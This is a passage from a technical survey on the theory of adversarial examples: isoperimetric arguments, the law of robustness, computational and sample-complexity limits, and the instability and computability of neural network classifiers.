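They could check optimality only for regrets between −1 and 1, so their claim that 10100 is optimal everywhere went beyond the region they computed. They also posed the problem of finding an explicit solution for five experts.

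All three conjectures are now theorems. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, found the formula and confirmed that 10100 is optimal at every position. COMB is optimal only where the first two experts are tied and the third and fourth are tied. The last part of the proof reduces to 21 inequalities in one variable, which a computer verified in exact arithmetic. Erhan Bayraktar and colleagues independently found an equivalent formula.

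Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, studied positions where one of six or more experts is far ahead. In these positions, an optimal pattern can select at most one expert besides the leader. Its first five entries must also be optimal for five experts, so they must be 10100, which leaves only 1010…0. But when three leaders are tied ahead of the rest, that pattern would make u curve more steeply than the equation allows. ChatGPT and Claude assisted with the proofs in both papers, and the main results have versions in the proof assistant Lean.

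The original conjecture of Gravin and colleagues concerns a game that starts with all experts tied, where COMB is still optimal for the five-expert equation. Refuting the conjecture requires following the discrete game as it moves away from ties, and Calder and Drenska have announced a separate proof that refutes it. The best strategy for six or more experts must change with the regrets, and nobody has yet identified it.

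## Isoperimetry and the claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable

Transport lower bounds, such as those of Pydi and Jog, imply extra errors only when inputs of different classes lie close together. Around 2018, several groups argued more broadly that in a high-dimensional space, even rare errors lie a short distance from almost every input, so any imperfect classifier is vulnerable almost everywhere. Their argument relies on isoperimetric inequalities, which give the minimum amount a set can grow when one adds every point within a given distance of it.

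### Rare errors with large neighbourhoods

Suppose each input is a vector of d independent standard normal entries. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, μ(E) its probability, and E^ε the set of points within Euclidean distance ε of E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, is

$$\mu(E^\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(E))+\varepsilon\big),$$

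where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. For example, the inputs whose first entry exceeds 2.33 have probability 1%, and fattening this set by ε lowers the threshold to 2.33 − ε. No other set of the same probability grows more slowly.

If errors have probability 1%, then Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These bounds do not depend on the dimension d, but the length of a typical input grows with it. That length is about √d, or 55 for the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, so a change of about 4% of it can turn a typical input into an error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) expresses the same effect as a mean squared change per entry, which tends to zero as the dimension grows.

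Error sets of other shapes are even easier to reach. A ball around the origin with probability 1% has a radius of about 53.8. Random inputs vary so little in length that half of them lie within 1.64 of this ball.

### The argument and its premises

To apply this to real classifiers, one has to accept three premises:

- The data fill the space evenly, like a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a sphere or cube.
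- Some errors always remain.
- The distance in the inequality is a good measure of how small a change is.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions. It proves that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this expression is about 0.10.

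Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any space with concentration of measure, meaning that almost every point lies near any set of probability at least ½. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from such a set. If the error rate exceeds α(b), an adversary who can move an input by a distance of up to b can reach an error from more than half of all inputs. To see why, suppose that at least half of all inputs were farther than b from every error. Then all but a share α(b) of the space would lie within b of those inputs. Because the error rate exceeds α(b), some errors would also lie within b of them, which is a contradiction. Since the vulnerable inputs have probability above ½, increasing the adversary's budget by b₂ makes all but a share α(b₂) of inputs vulnerable.

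Their theorem also covers attacks that change a limited number of entries. If the entries are independent, with any distributions, and the classifier has a 1% error rate, an adversary who can change 169 of 3,072 entries can make it fail on at least 99% of inputs. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

Gilmer and Mahloujifar and their colleagues both judge the answer at the altered input by the true label there, so their theorems need some initial errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the original input's label, as is usual, and don't need to assume any. They consider images in the unit cube and a class whose label covers at most half of it. If the density of that class never exceeds U, the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, either immediately or after a Euclidean change of at most ε, is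 at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For a class that fills the cube uniformly, U is 1, and the share at ε = 1 is at least 99.97%. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the cube's diagonal is 55.

### Whether errors have to remain

Adversarial examples are avoidable on the concentric spheres. A rule that compares the length of the input with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors among 20 million random test points. But an attack that moved inputs only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A simpler network with quadratic units reached a perfect solution when it had unlimited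 data. With a million examples, it made no errors on random test points, but more than half of its 500 coefficients lay outside the range that a perfect solution requires.

Where errors remain, reducing them improves robustness slowly. In the Gaussian case, doubling the distance within which half of all inputs have an error, from 2.33 to 4.65, requires lowering the error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. The premise that errors remain is realistic for images, because no known classifier of natural photographs is perfect and some photographs are ambiguous even to people.

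*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the inequality to noisy copies of an image, which are Gaussian by construction. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the copies with noise of standard deviation σ, at least half lie within 2.33σ of an error. According to the paper, adversarial training makes CIFAR-10 networks more robust mostly by lowering their error rates in Gaussian noise. This version of the argument requires no assumption about how images are distributed, but it explains vulnerability only to the extent that networks misclassify noisy images.

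### Whether images fill the space

Shafahi and colleagues' bound depends heavily on the density limit U. If a class is uniform over images whose pixels use only the darker half of their range, U is 2³⁰⁷² and the bound gives no guarantee unless ε is at least about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. Real images occupy a much smaller part of the cube than this.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that high dimension alone doesn't make a problem vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies every Euclidean distance by b. They proved that the smallest perturbation that defeats every classifier grows by the same factor, so it is unchanged relative to the distances between images. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have about as many pixel values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier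 to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of photographs. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and the norm.

One can also try to measure concentration directly by searching for a set that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when fattened. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for doing so from samples. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much smaller values by searching among half-spaces. The table gives their results for the maximum norm.

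| Data | Minimum share of errors | Budget | Share within reach of an error, 2019 method | Share within reach of an error, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 784 dimensions | 5% | 1 | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The exact value for the Gaussian row is 26.0%, so the half-space method works well where we can check it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the result means that a classifier could be wrong on 5% of images and have an adversarial risk of only about 6%. Real networks have a much higher adversarial risk, so Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of their vulnerability. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap for MNIST in the Euclidean norm. They constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from an image on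 average. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the nearest error was only 1.3 away on average.

But no training method would produce a classifier that errs on exactly one such half-space. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the search ignores the labels, whereas real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous images. They score each image by 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If 60% of people choose cat, the official label, and 30% choose dog, the score is 0.7. The images that robust CIFAR-10 networks got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with an average below 0.1 across all test images. They then required the error set to have an average score of at least 0.17 and to contain at least 8% of the images. This lowered the estimated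 limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to 82%, while the best network of the time reached 66%. The 82% is not a proven limit, because a better search might find a set that grows more slowly.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose the inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and some classifier has adversarial risk at most δ against Euclidean perturbations of size up to ε. They prove that at least one class then has at least 1 − δ of its probability mass in a set whose volume is at most e^{−dε} times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class. This is because the points whose label no such perturbation can change lie at least ε inside the region's boundary, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near the boundary. For example, shrinking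 the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated on its own set and rarely has points within 2ε of another class's set. The classifier gives each set's label to every point within ε of it. Small volume alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set.

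Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere, where the earlier theorems seemed to rule out robustness. The distance of class 1 points from a fixed point P is uniform between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. If the boundary is at distance 0.1 from P, an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can reach 10% of class 1 and, in high dimensions, almost none of class 2. The adversarial risk is then about 5% if the classes are equally common. This doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues, because the density of class 1 is infinite at P. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists and don't give a general method for finding it.

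### Whether the norm measures small changes

The choice of norm matters most when it is the maximum norm, the usual one for images. In Gaussian space, the isoperimetric bound is the same for the maximum norm as for the Euclidean norm, and an error set defined by a single entry attains it. With an error rate of 1%, the adversary may therefore need a budget of 2.33 to reach half of the inputs. That budget is a small fraction of the input's length in the Euclidean norm, but in the maximum norm it allows every entry to change by 2.33 standard deviations, which is a large change.

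The cube behaves the same way. If the boundary is at the middle of one pixel's range, perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm can move only 6% of uniformly distributed images across it. Shafahi and colleagues found that their guarantees are weak in this norm and that nothing much stronger is possible in general.

Neither norm matches human perception exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives this as one reason for treating the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

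### The law of robustness

Isoperimetry also leads to a lower bound on the size of smooth models. A model with as many adjustable parameters as training examples can usually fit every label. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more. Let n be the number of examples, d the dimension, p the number of parameters and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. If the average squared training error is at most σ² − η for some positive η, then with high probability

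$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant and ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes that:

- the inputs come from a distribution with an isoperimetric property, or a mixture of such distributions, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1;
- the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain some noise;
- the parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.

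Suppose there are 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the size of MNIST, and we ignore constants and the factor η/σ. A model with 60,000 parameters must then have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28. Reducing it to 1 requires 47 million parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. On isoperimetric data, a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. Such a function, if fixed in advance, therefore fits n random labels of 1 and −1 with probability at most about e^{−nd/L²}. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

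Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so a model can store every training input with its label and place a smooth bump at each input, with the label as its height. This model fits the data with a bounded slope, but it is 0 at almost every new input. The law therefore gives a size that smooth fitting requires, but it doesn't guarantee that a model of that size is accurate or robust on new data. It also concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the space, which may be far from any real input.

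Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments used the maximum norm and measured accuracy on new images.

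The factor d depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution. In the MNIST-sized example, this bound is already down to 1 at 60,000 parameters. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which studies how the law relates to robustness on new data, reports that later work has extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

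### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too much computation. Suppose each input begins with an entry of 0.01 or −0.01 that gives the label, followed by a long string of 1s and −1s. The label is also a function of that string, computed with a secret 128-bit key. The function is pseudorandom, so without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its values from coin tosses.

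An ordinary learner can read the first entry and make no errors. An adversary with a maximum-norm budget of 0.01 can set that entry to zero but cannot flip any of the others. After this attack, someone who knows the key can still classify every input correctly, but an efficient learner without it does no better than chance on new strings. The difficulty is computational, since about 150 examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong key, but the learner would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. The example meets the demanding definition in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), under which a single efficient attack must defeat every efficiently learned classifier.

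Sébastien Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn had raised this possibility in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). They constructed a task that a learner with unlimited computing time can solve robustly from few examples, but that no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can. Algorithms in this model see only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. They also proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier whenever one exists. Computation can therefore be the obstacle, but nobody has shown that it is for natural images.

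Computational limits can also restrict the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs classifiers that make many errors close to ordinary inputs, but an attacker with limited computing power rarely finds these errors.

### Learning from a finite sample

Without an adversary, whether a family of classifiers is learnable depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample lets a learner do nearly as well as the best member of the family, whatever the data distribution. The learner can choose the member with the fewest training errors. Adversarial training follows the same strategy but counts adversarial errors instead.

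Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that this strategy can fail under attack, even when the VC dimension is 1. Their example uses 3m points, for any m, with disjoint perturbation sets and the label 1. Each classifier in the family labels all these points correctly but is fragile at m of them, meaning that it gives the wrong label somewhere in each of their perturbation sets. The data are uniform over 2m of the points, and one classifier is fragile only at the other m.

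A learner who has seen m examples can choose a classifier that is robust on all of them. Its m fragile points must then lie among the points the learner has not seen, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which of those can occur. On average, at least half of the fragile points can occur, so the adversarial error is at least (m/2)/(2m), or 25%. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no sample size is enough for every distribution.

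The difficulty disappears if the learner may choose a classifier outside the family. In this example, always answering 1 makes no errors. Montasser and colleagues prove that some learner of this kind, called improper, succeeds for every family with finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation. Their method can need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, as Montasser acknowledges in the thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023). Hanneke and Shaeiri's 2026 bound on the sample size removes this exponential dependence.

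## What changes when the classifier must be a neural network

Many of the theorems so far assume the non-parametric setting, but an engineer can only adjust the weights of a chosen network to fit a finite set of examples. Training may then fail to produce the best robust region, either because no choice of weights gives that region or because the training procedure does not find it from those examples. Another effect of this restriction, discussed earlier under the law of robustness, is that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly.

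### A limit theorem for two-layer networks

In the non-parametric setting, a vanishing budget selects a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for networks trained on samples. Their networks have one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and an output layer:

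$$f(x)=b_0+\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights that engineers routinely add to the training loss:

$$R_{WD}=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^m\big(a_i^2+\|w_i\|_2^2\big).$$

Different weights can give the same function. For example, a neuron with a = 4 and a vector w of length 1 computes the same function if a is halved and w and b are doubled, but its contribution to the weight decay penalty falls from 8.5 to 4. The Barron semi-norm [f]_B is the lowest weight decay penalty among all ways of writing f as such a network, including infinitely wide ones, so it measures the complexity of f rather than of a particular set of weights.

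The learner minimises

$$\widehat R_n(f)+\varepsilon_n\,\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\varepsilon_n}(f)+\lambda_n R_{WD},$$

where the first term is the average loss on n examples and the second contains the adversarial total variation, computed on the same examples. For the absolute loss |f(x) − y| and outputs between 0 and 1, these two terms add up to the adversarial risk. For cross-entropy they do not, and the objective is then a variant of adversarial training.

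As the sample grows, the width m, the budget ε and the strength λ of the weight decay have to change together:

$$\frac{(\ln n)^{3/2}}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt n}\to0,\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to0,\qquad \frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}\to\alpha\quad\text{with }0<\alpha<\infty .$$

As in the non-parametric case, the proof divides the excess risk by ε, which magnifies every other error. The average loss on n examples differs from the true risk by about 1/√n, up to logarithms, and approximating the limiting function with m neurons adds an error of about 1/√m. The first two conditions make these errors negligible even after dividing by ε. The third keeps the weight decay strong enough to stop the weights from growing without limit.

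One choice that works is m = n and λ = ε = n^{−1/3}. These exponents do not depend on the input dimension, whereas the finite-sample bounds of Morris and colleagues require a number of points that grows exponentially with it. Lunk and colleagues avoid this growth because functions with a bounded Barron semi-norm form a much smaller family than all measurable classifiers. The limit may still be far away, since with this choice, and ignoring constants, the first ratio is about 5 at a million examples and falls below 1 only beyond 10¹³.

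Under these conditions, some subsequence of the trained networks almost surely converges to a function that minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\big(\rho_0(x)+\rho_1(x)\big)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

among all functions with the lowest standard risk. The integral plays the part of the weighted perimeter. It averages the gradient of the classifier, measured in the dual of the adversary's norm, over the data.

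The theorem assumes that the class densities are continuous and that some function with finite Barron semi-norm attains the lowest risk. Such a function must be continuous. With the absolute loss, the best output is 1 where class 1 is more likely and 0 where class 0 is, so a continuous optimum exists only if a band where the classes are equally likely separates the two regions. The two bell curves have no such band. With cross-entropy, the best score at each input is the log-odds, which can be continuous but is unique, so the limiting penalty does not affect which optimum is selected. The selection therefore matters mainly when the data do not determine the label over a whole region.

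### Why maximum-norm attacks favour sparse gradients

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's score, usually by the size of the corresponding entry of the gradient. Researchers had noticed that adversarially trained networks produce maps concentrated on a few pixels, while ordinary training produces maps that look like noise. Lunk and colleagues explain this by the dual norm, which for maximum-norm attacks is the sum of absolute values. Penalising this sum favours zeros, as in the lasso.

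Suppose one pixel always has half the value of another, and a linear score must equal the brighter pixel's value. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both work. A maximum-norm attack with a budget of 0.1 can change the first score by 0.10 and the second by 0.12, so relying on a single pixel is more robust to this attack. A Euclidean attack of the same size can change the scores by 0.100 and 0.089 respectively, so spreading the weight is more robust. On a bounded region, the Barron semi-norm of a linear score is the Euclidean length of its weights, so it is also smaller when the weight is spread. In this example, the combined penalty still selects (1, 0) if α is at most 1.

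Lunk and colleagues first tested the idea on points spread evenly over a square of side 2. In a central square of side 1, the two labels are equally likely. Elsewhere, the labels follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, so no classifier can exceed 80% accuracy. They trained networks of 2,000 neurons on 1,000 points with an attack budget of 0.24. With ordinary training, the boundary oscillated wildly through the central square. Adversarial training and the total-variation objective gave much simpler boundaries, with stretches parallel to the axes. With Euclidean attacks, the boundary ran roughly along the diagonal.

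The geometry only partly explains this. The boundary has to connect two opposite corners of the central square. In the Euclidean norm, the diagonal has length 1.41 and a path along the sides has length 2, so the diagonal has the smaller penalty. The maximum-norm penalty measures each segment by the sum of its horizontal and vertical extents, so the diagonal and any staircase between the corners all have length 2. The total variation therefore permits axis-parallel boundaries but does not require them, and either the Barron term or the training itself must break the tie. The experiment also used cross-entropy and discontinuous densities, so it illustrates the theorem without satisfying its assumptions.

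The image experiments used two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden neurons, trained to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Hoyer's scale measures the sparsity of a gradient, from 0 when all entries have the same size to 1 when only one is nonzero. The gradients scored about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the total-variation objective. The robust gradients are sparser than the ordinary ones but still far from sparse, since a list of 3,072 independent normal random numbers would score about 0.21.

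In deeper networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, gradients also became sparser as the training budget grew, and even a small budget had this effect with almost no change in accuracy on unperturbed images. Few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were very small. On CIFAR-10, training against Euclidean attacks lowered the sum of the entries' absolute values without increasing Hoyer sparsity. This is good evidence for the explanation, because if robustness in general caused sparsity, Euclidean training would have made the gradients sparser too.

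In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the sparsity of a saliency map by its Gini index, which is 0 when all entries are equal and approaches 1 as a few entries dominate. They also measured how much the map changes relative to changes in the network's output; lower values are better.

| Data | Training budget | Sparsity, ordinary | Sparsity, adversarial | Map instability, ordinary | Map instability, adversarial |
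|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 1/255 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 |

The small gain on ImageNette may be due to the much smaller budget. On all three data sets, the sparser maps were also less stable by this measure, so a sparser map is not necessarily a more reliable explanation.

The limit theorem does not cover these deep networks. Lunk and colleagues know of no counterpart to the Barron space for deep feedforward networks. One exists for deep residual networks, and they expect the result to extend to those. The theorem also describes the limit as the budget ε tends to zero, so it cannot explain why sparsity keeps rising as the budget grows. Finally, it requires training to bring the objective within a margin of its global minimum, and this margin must shrink faster than ε. At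 a budget of 0.01, the gap would have to be well below 0.01, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent gets that close on a non-convex problem.

### Data that defeat a fixed architecture

In the limit theorem, the network grows with the sample. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that some classification problems require this growth. For any fixed ReLU architecture, every accurate network of that architecture is unstable once the sample from such a problem is large enough, although some larger network is both accurate and stable on the same data.

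The construction needs only two coordinates. The true label depends on the first, and is 0 when that coordinate is between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on in narrower and narrower bands. In one version, the data points have first coordinates 2/3, 2/5, 2/7, …, one in each band. The second coordinate is 0 for points labelled 0 and a tiny number δ for points labelled 1.

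1. A network can divide the second coordinate by δ and return the result. It classifies every point correctly, however many there are, using a single neuron per layer.
2. An adversary subtracts δ from the second coordinate of the 1s. Their true labels stay the same, but now all the points lie on one line with alternating labels.
3. Along a line, a ReLU network is piecewise linear. With one hidden layer of 10 neurons it has at most 11 pieces. On each piece the score only rises or only falls, so the answer changes at most once.
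4. If there are 33 points, the network must therefore get at least six of them wrong. If it was right on the original data, all six are 1s that the adversary moved by δ.

The same tiny shift makes the network misclassify all six points, and δ can be smaller than any chosen limit on the perturbation size. A wider network can instead classify using the bands in the first coordinate, without using the second, and is then correct throughout a small ball around every point. In the general theorem, the guaranteed radius of these balls shrinks like n^{−4} for a sample of size n.

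Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method can cure this instability while the dimensions of the network stay fixed, and that adversarial training would only trade accuracy for stability. But the theorem applies only to very large samples. For hidden layers with N₁, …, N_{L−1} neurons, finding q unstable points requires at least

$$C\,\big[q\,(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}$$

training and validation points, for some constant C. With two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and q = 1, this is about 10⁹ times C. With ten such layers it is about 10⁴⁵ times C. An engineer who chooses a larger network for a larger data set may never reach this regime.

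The labels are also unlike those of photographs. From the 16th band on, each band is narrower than 1/255, the smallest difference between two brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The mechanism is more plausible than the data, since a network could learn to rely on a feature that predicts the label perfectly but that a tiny change destroys, as in the secret key example. How much of image classifiers' vulnerability comes from such features is an empirical question.

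Instability can also arise when the architecture is large enough. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) construct data for which a stable and an unstable network share the same architecture and both have zero loss. The unstable network outputs 1 inside a cube, and about half of the data points are at its corners. A small random step from a corner in d dimensions stays inside the cube only if it points inwards in every coordinate, which has probability 2^{−d}. With probability above 99.9%, a sample of 10,000 contains at least 4,800 points that are unstable in this way.

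Moving the boundary slightly outwards makes the network stable. The weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close, because multiplying the score by a tiny positive factor doesn't change its sign. Neither an ordinary training loss nor a penalty on large weights can distinguish the two networks, but an adversarial loss can, because the unstable network's boundary runs through the data. According to the 2023 paper, adversarial training is a possible remedy, but checking a whole ball around each input may take too much computation in high dimensions.

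These data resemble real images even less than the alternating bands do. Almost any small random change makes the unstable network misclassify, whereas image classifiers usually withstand random changes of the size that adversaries use and fail only when the change is found by a deliberate search. Still, the example shows that zero training error and small weights together do not determine whether a network is stable.

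### Measuring the stability of a function that jumps

A small Lipschitz constant is not enough either. In the cube example, multiplying the score by a small positive factor can make its Lipschitz constant arbitrarily small without changing any label. One has to compare the constant with the margin, the difference between the highest score and the second highest. If each score has a Lipschitz constant of L, changing the input by a distance r reduces the margin m by at most 2Lr, so the label stays the same for any r below m/(2L). The points at the corners of the cube have a margin of zero, so they get no guarantee. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) uses a margin guarantee of this kind to certify existing classifiers and to motivate training networks with a small Lipschitz constant.

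This approach measures the Lipschitz constant of the scores. The labels jump at the decision boundary, so their Lipschitz constant is infinite for every classifier that uses more than one label on a connected region. Leaving a gap between the classes makes the constant finite, but it then depends on the numbers used as labels. If the classes are labelled 0 and 1, changing the 1 to 1,000 multiplies the constant by 1,000.

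Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, propose a measure without these defects. Let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point with a different label. The class stability of a classifier f on a bounded region M is

$$S(f)=\int_M h(x)\,dx=\int_0^\infty \mathrm{vol}\{x\in M:\ h(x)>\varepsilon\}\,d\varepsilon .$$

The second form takes the volume of the certifiable points for each budget ε and adds up these volumes over all budgets.

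A classifier on the interval from −1 to 1 that switches labels at 0 has a class stability of 1, counting only points in the interval. One that switches at −½ has a class stability of 1.25, because more of the interval lies far from the boundary. A classifier that gives rational and irrational numbers different labels has a class stability of 0. All three have an infinite Lipschitz constant.

Liu and Hansen prove that stable networks exist: for any classifier f on a bounded region and any ε > 0, some network gives the same label as f at every point more than ε from the decision boundary. If a point lies 0.5 from the boundary and ε is 0.01, the network gives the same label to every point less than 0.49 away.

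The proof assigns each class i the score h(x) where f(x) = i and 0 elsewhere. These scores are continuous because h falls to zero at the boundary, so by the universal approximation theorem a network can approximate them to within ε/2. At a point more than ε from the boundary, the network's score is then above ε/2 for the correct class and below ε/2 for every other class. The network may have one hidden layer of unlimited width, or unlimited depth with a width of d + q + 2 for d inputs and q classes. Its size may depend on f and ε, so the theorem is consistent with the instability of fixed architectures.

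A second theorem shows that, for any finite list of stable points, there is a network that labels those points correctly, disagrees with f only on a set of small volume, and has class stability nearly as high as that of f, or higher. The theorem uses a version of h that ignores sets of zero volume. Under this version, the classifier that separates rational from irrational numbers counts as stable, even though an adversary could change its answer with an arbitrarily small step.

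Class stability also does not depend on where the data lie. Because photographs fill little of the space of possible images, a network could have a decision boundary close to every photograph and still have high class stability. The nonlocal perimeter does not have this defect. Both theorems prove only that a network exists, and Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can compute it.

### Networks that no algorithm can compute

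Bastounis and colleagues show that, for some training sets, a network that nearly minimises the training loss exists, but no algorithm can reliably compute even its outputs on the training points. No randomised algorithm can succeed on all these training sets with probability above ½.

The algorithm can read any finite number of digits of each coordinate of the data. In the construction with alternating bands, a small architecture can fit the data perfectly if δ is positive but not if δ is 0. An algorithm that has read only zeros cannot determine whether δ is positive or 0, no matter how many digits it has read, and the two cases require clearly different outputs. This difficulty is unrelated to local minima or computing time. It disappears if the data have a known, finite number of digits, as stored images do, although the best network may still change abruptly when the last digit changes.

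Bungert and colleagues, in their editorial for the special issue, group this work with an article by Gazdag, Antun and Hansen on interval networks. An interval network is a pair of networks whose outputs bound the output of a given network Φ from below and above for every input. The width of the interval is meant to measure how uncertain Φ is. *Interval Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a method for training such pairs. Gazdag and colleagues study this method for inverse problems, in which Φ reconstructs an object x, such as a medical image, from measurements y = Ax. The training objective rewards intervals that contain the true x and penalises wide ones.

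Suppose x consists of two numbers and the only measurement, y, is their sum. The objects (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) both give y = 0.4. If the training set contains both, the best interval for the first number at y = 0.4 should run from about 0.1 to 0.3. If the second object is instead (0.1, 0.3 + 10⁻⁵⁰), the two measurements differ, and a flexible enough pair of networks can give an interval of width zero at each measurement. An algorithm that has read only 40 digits of the data cannot distinguish the two training sets, and if it reads more digits, a smaller difference causes the same problem.

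Gazdag and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the measurements do not determine x uniquely, x has at least two entries and the penalty on width is small enough. There are then infinitely many collections of training sets for which no algorithm, randomised or not, can compute an optimal pair to a certain fixed accuracy on every set in the collection. For objects of length at most 1, this accuracy can be any number below 1/16. The theorem holds even if the algorithm is given a well-trained Φ. A computed interval may be too narrow, understating the uncertainty, or too wide, and in general the user cannot tell which. An attacker could also change the intervals substantially by altering the training data imperceptibly.

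The result concerns optimal intervals. Valid intervals are easy to compute, for instance by adding a constant to the output of Φ and subtracting it, but their width does not indicate where Φ is uncertain. If one knows in advance that distinct measurements in the training set differ by at least some minimum amount, an algorithm can read enough digits to tell them apart, which removes this particular obstacle.

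## How theory and measured robustness check each other

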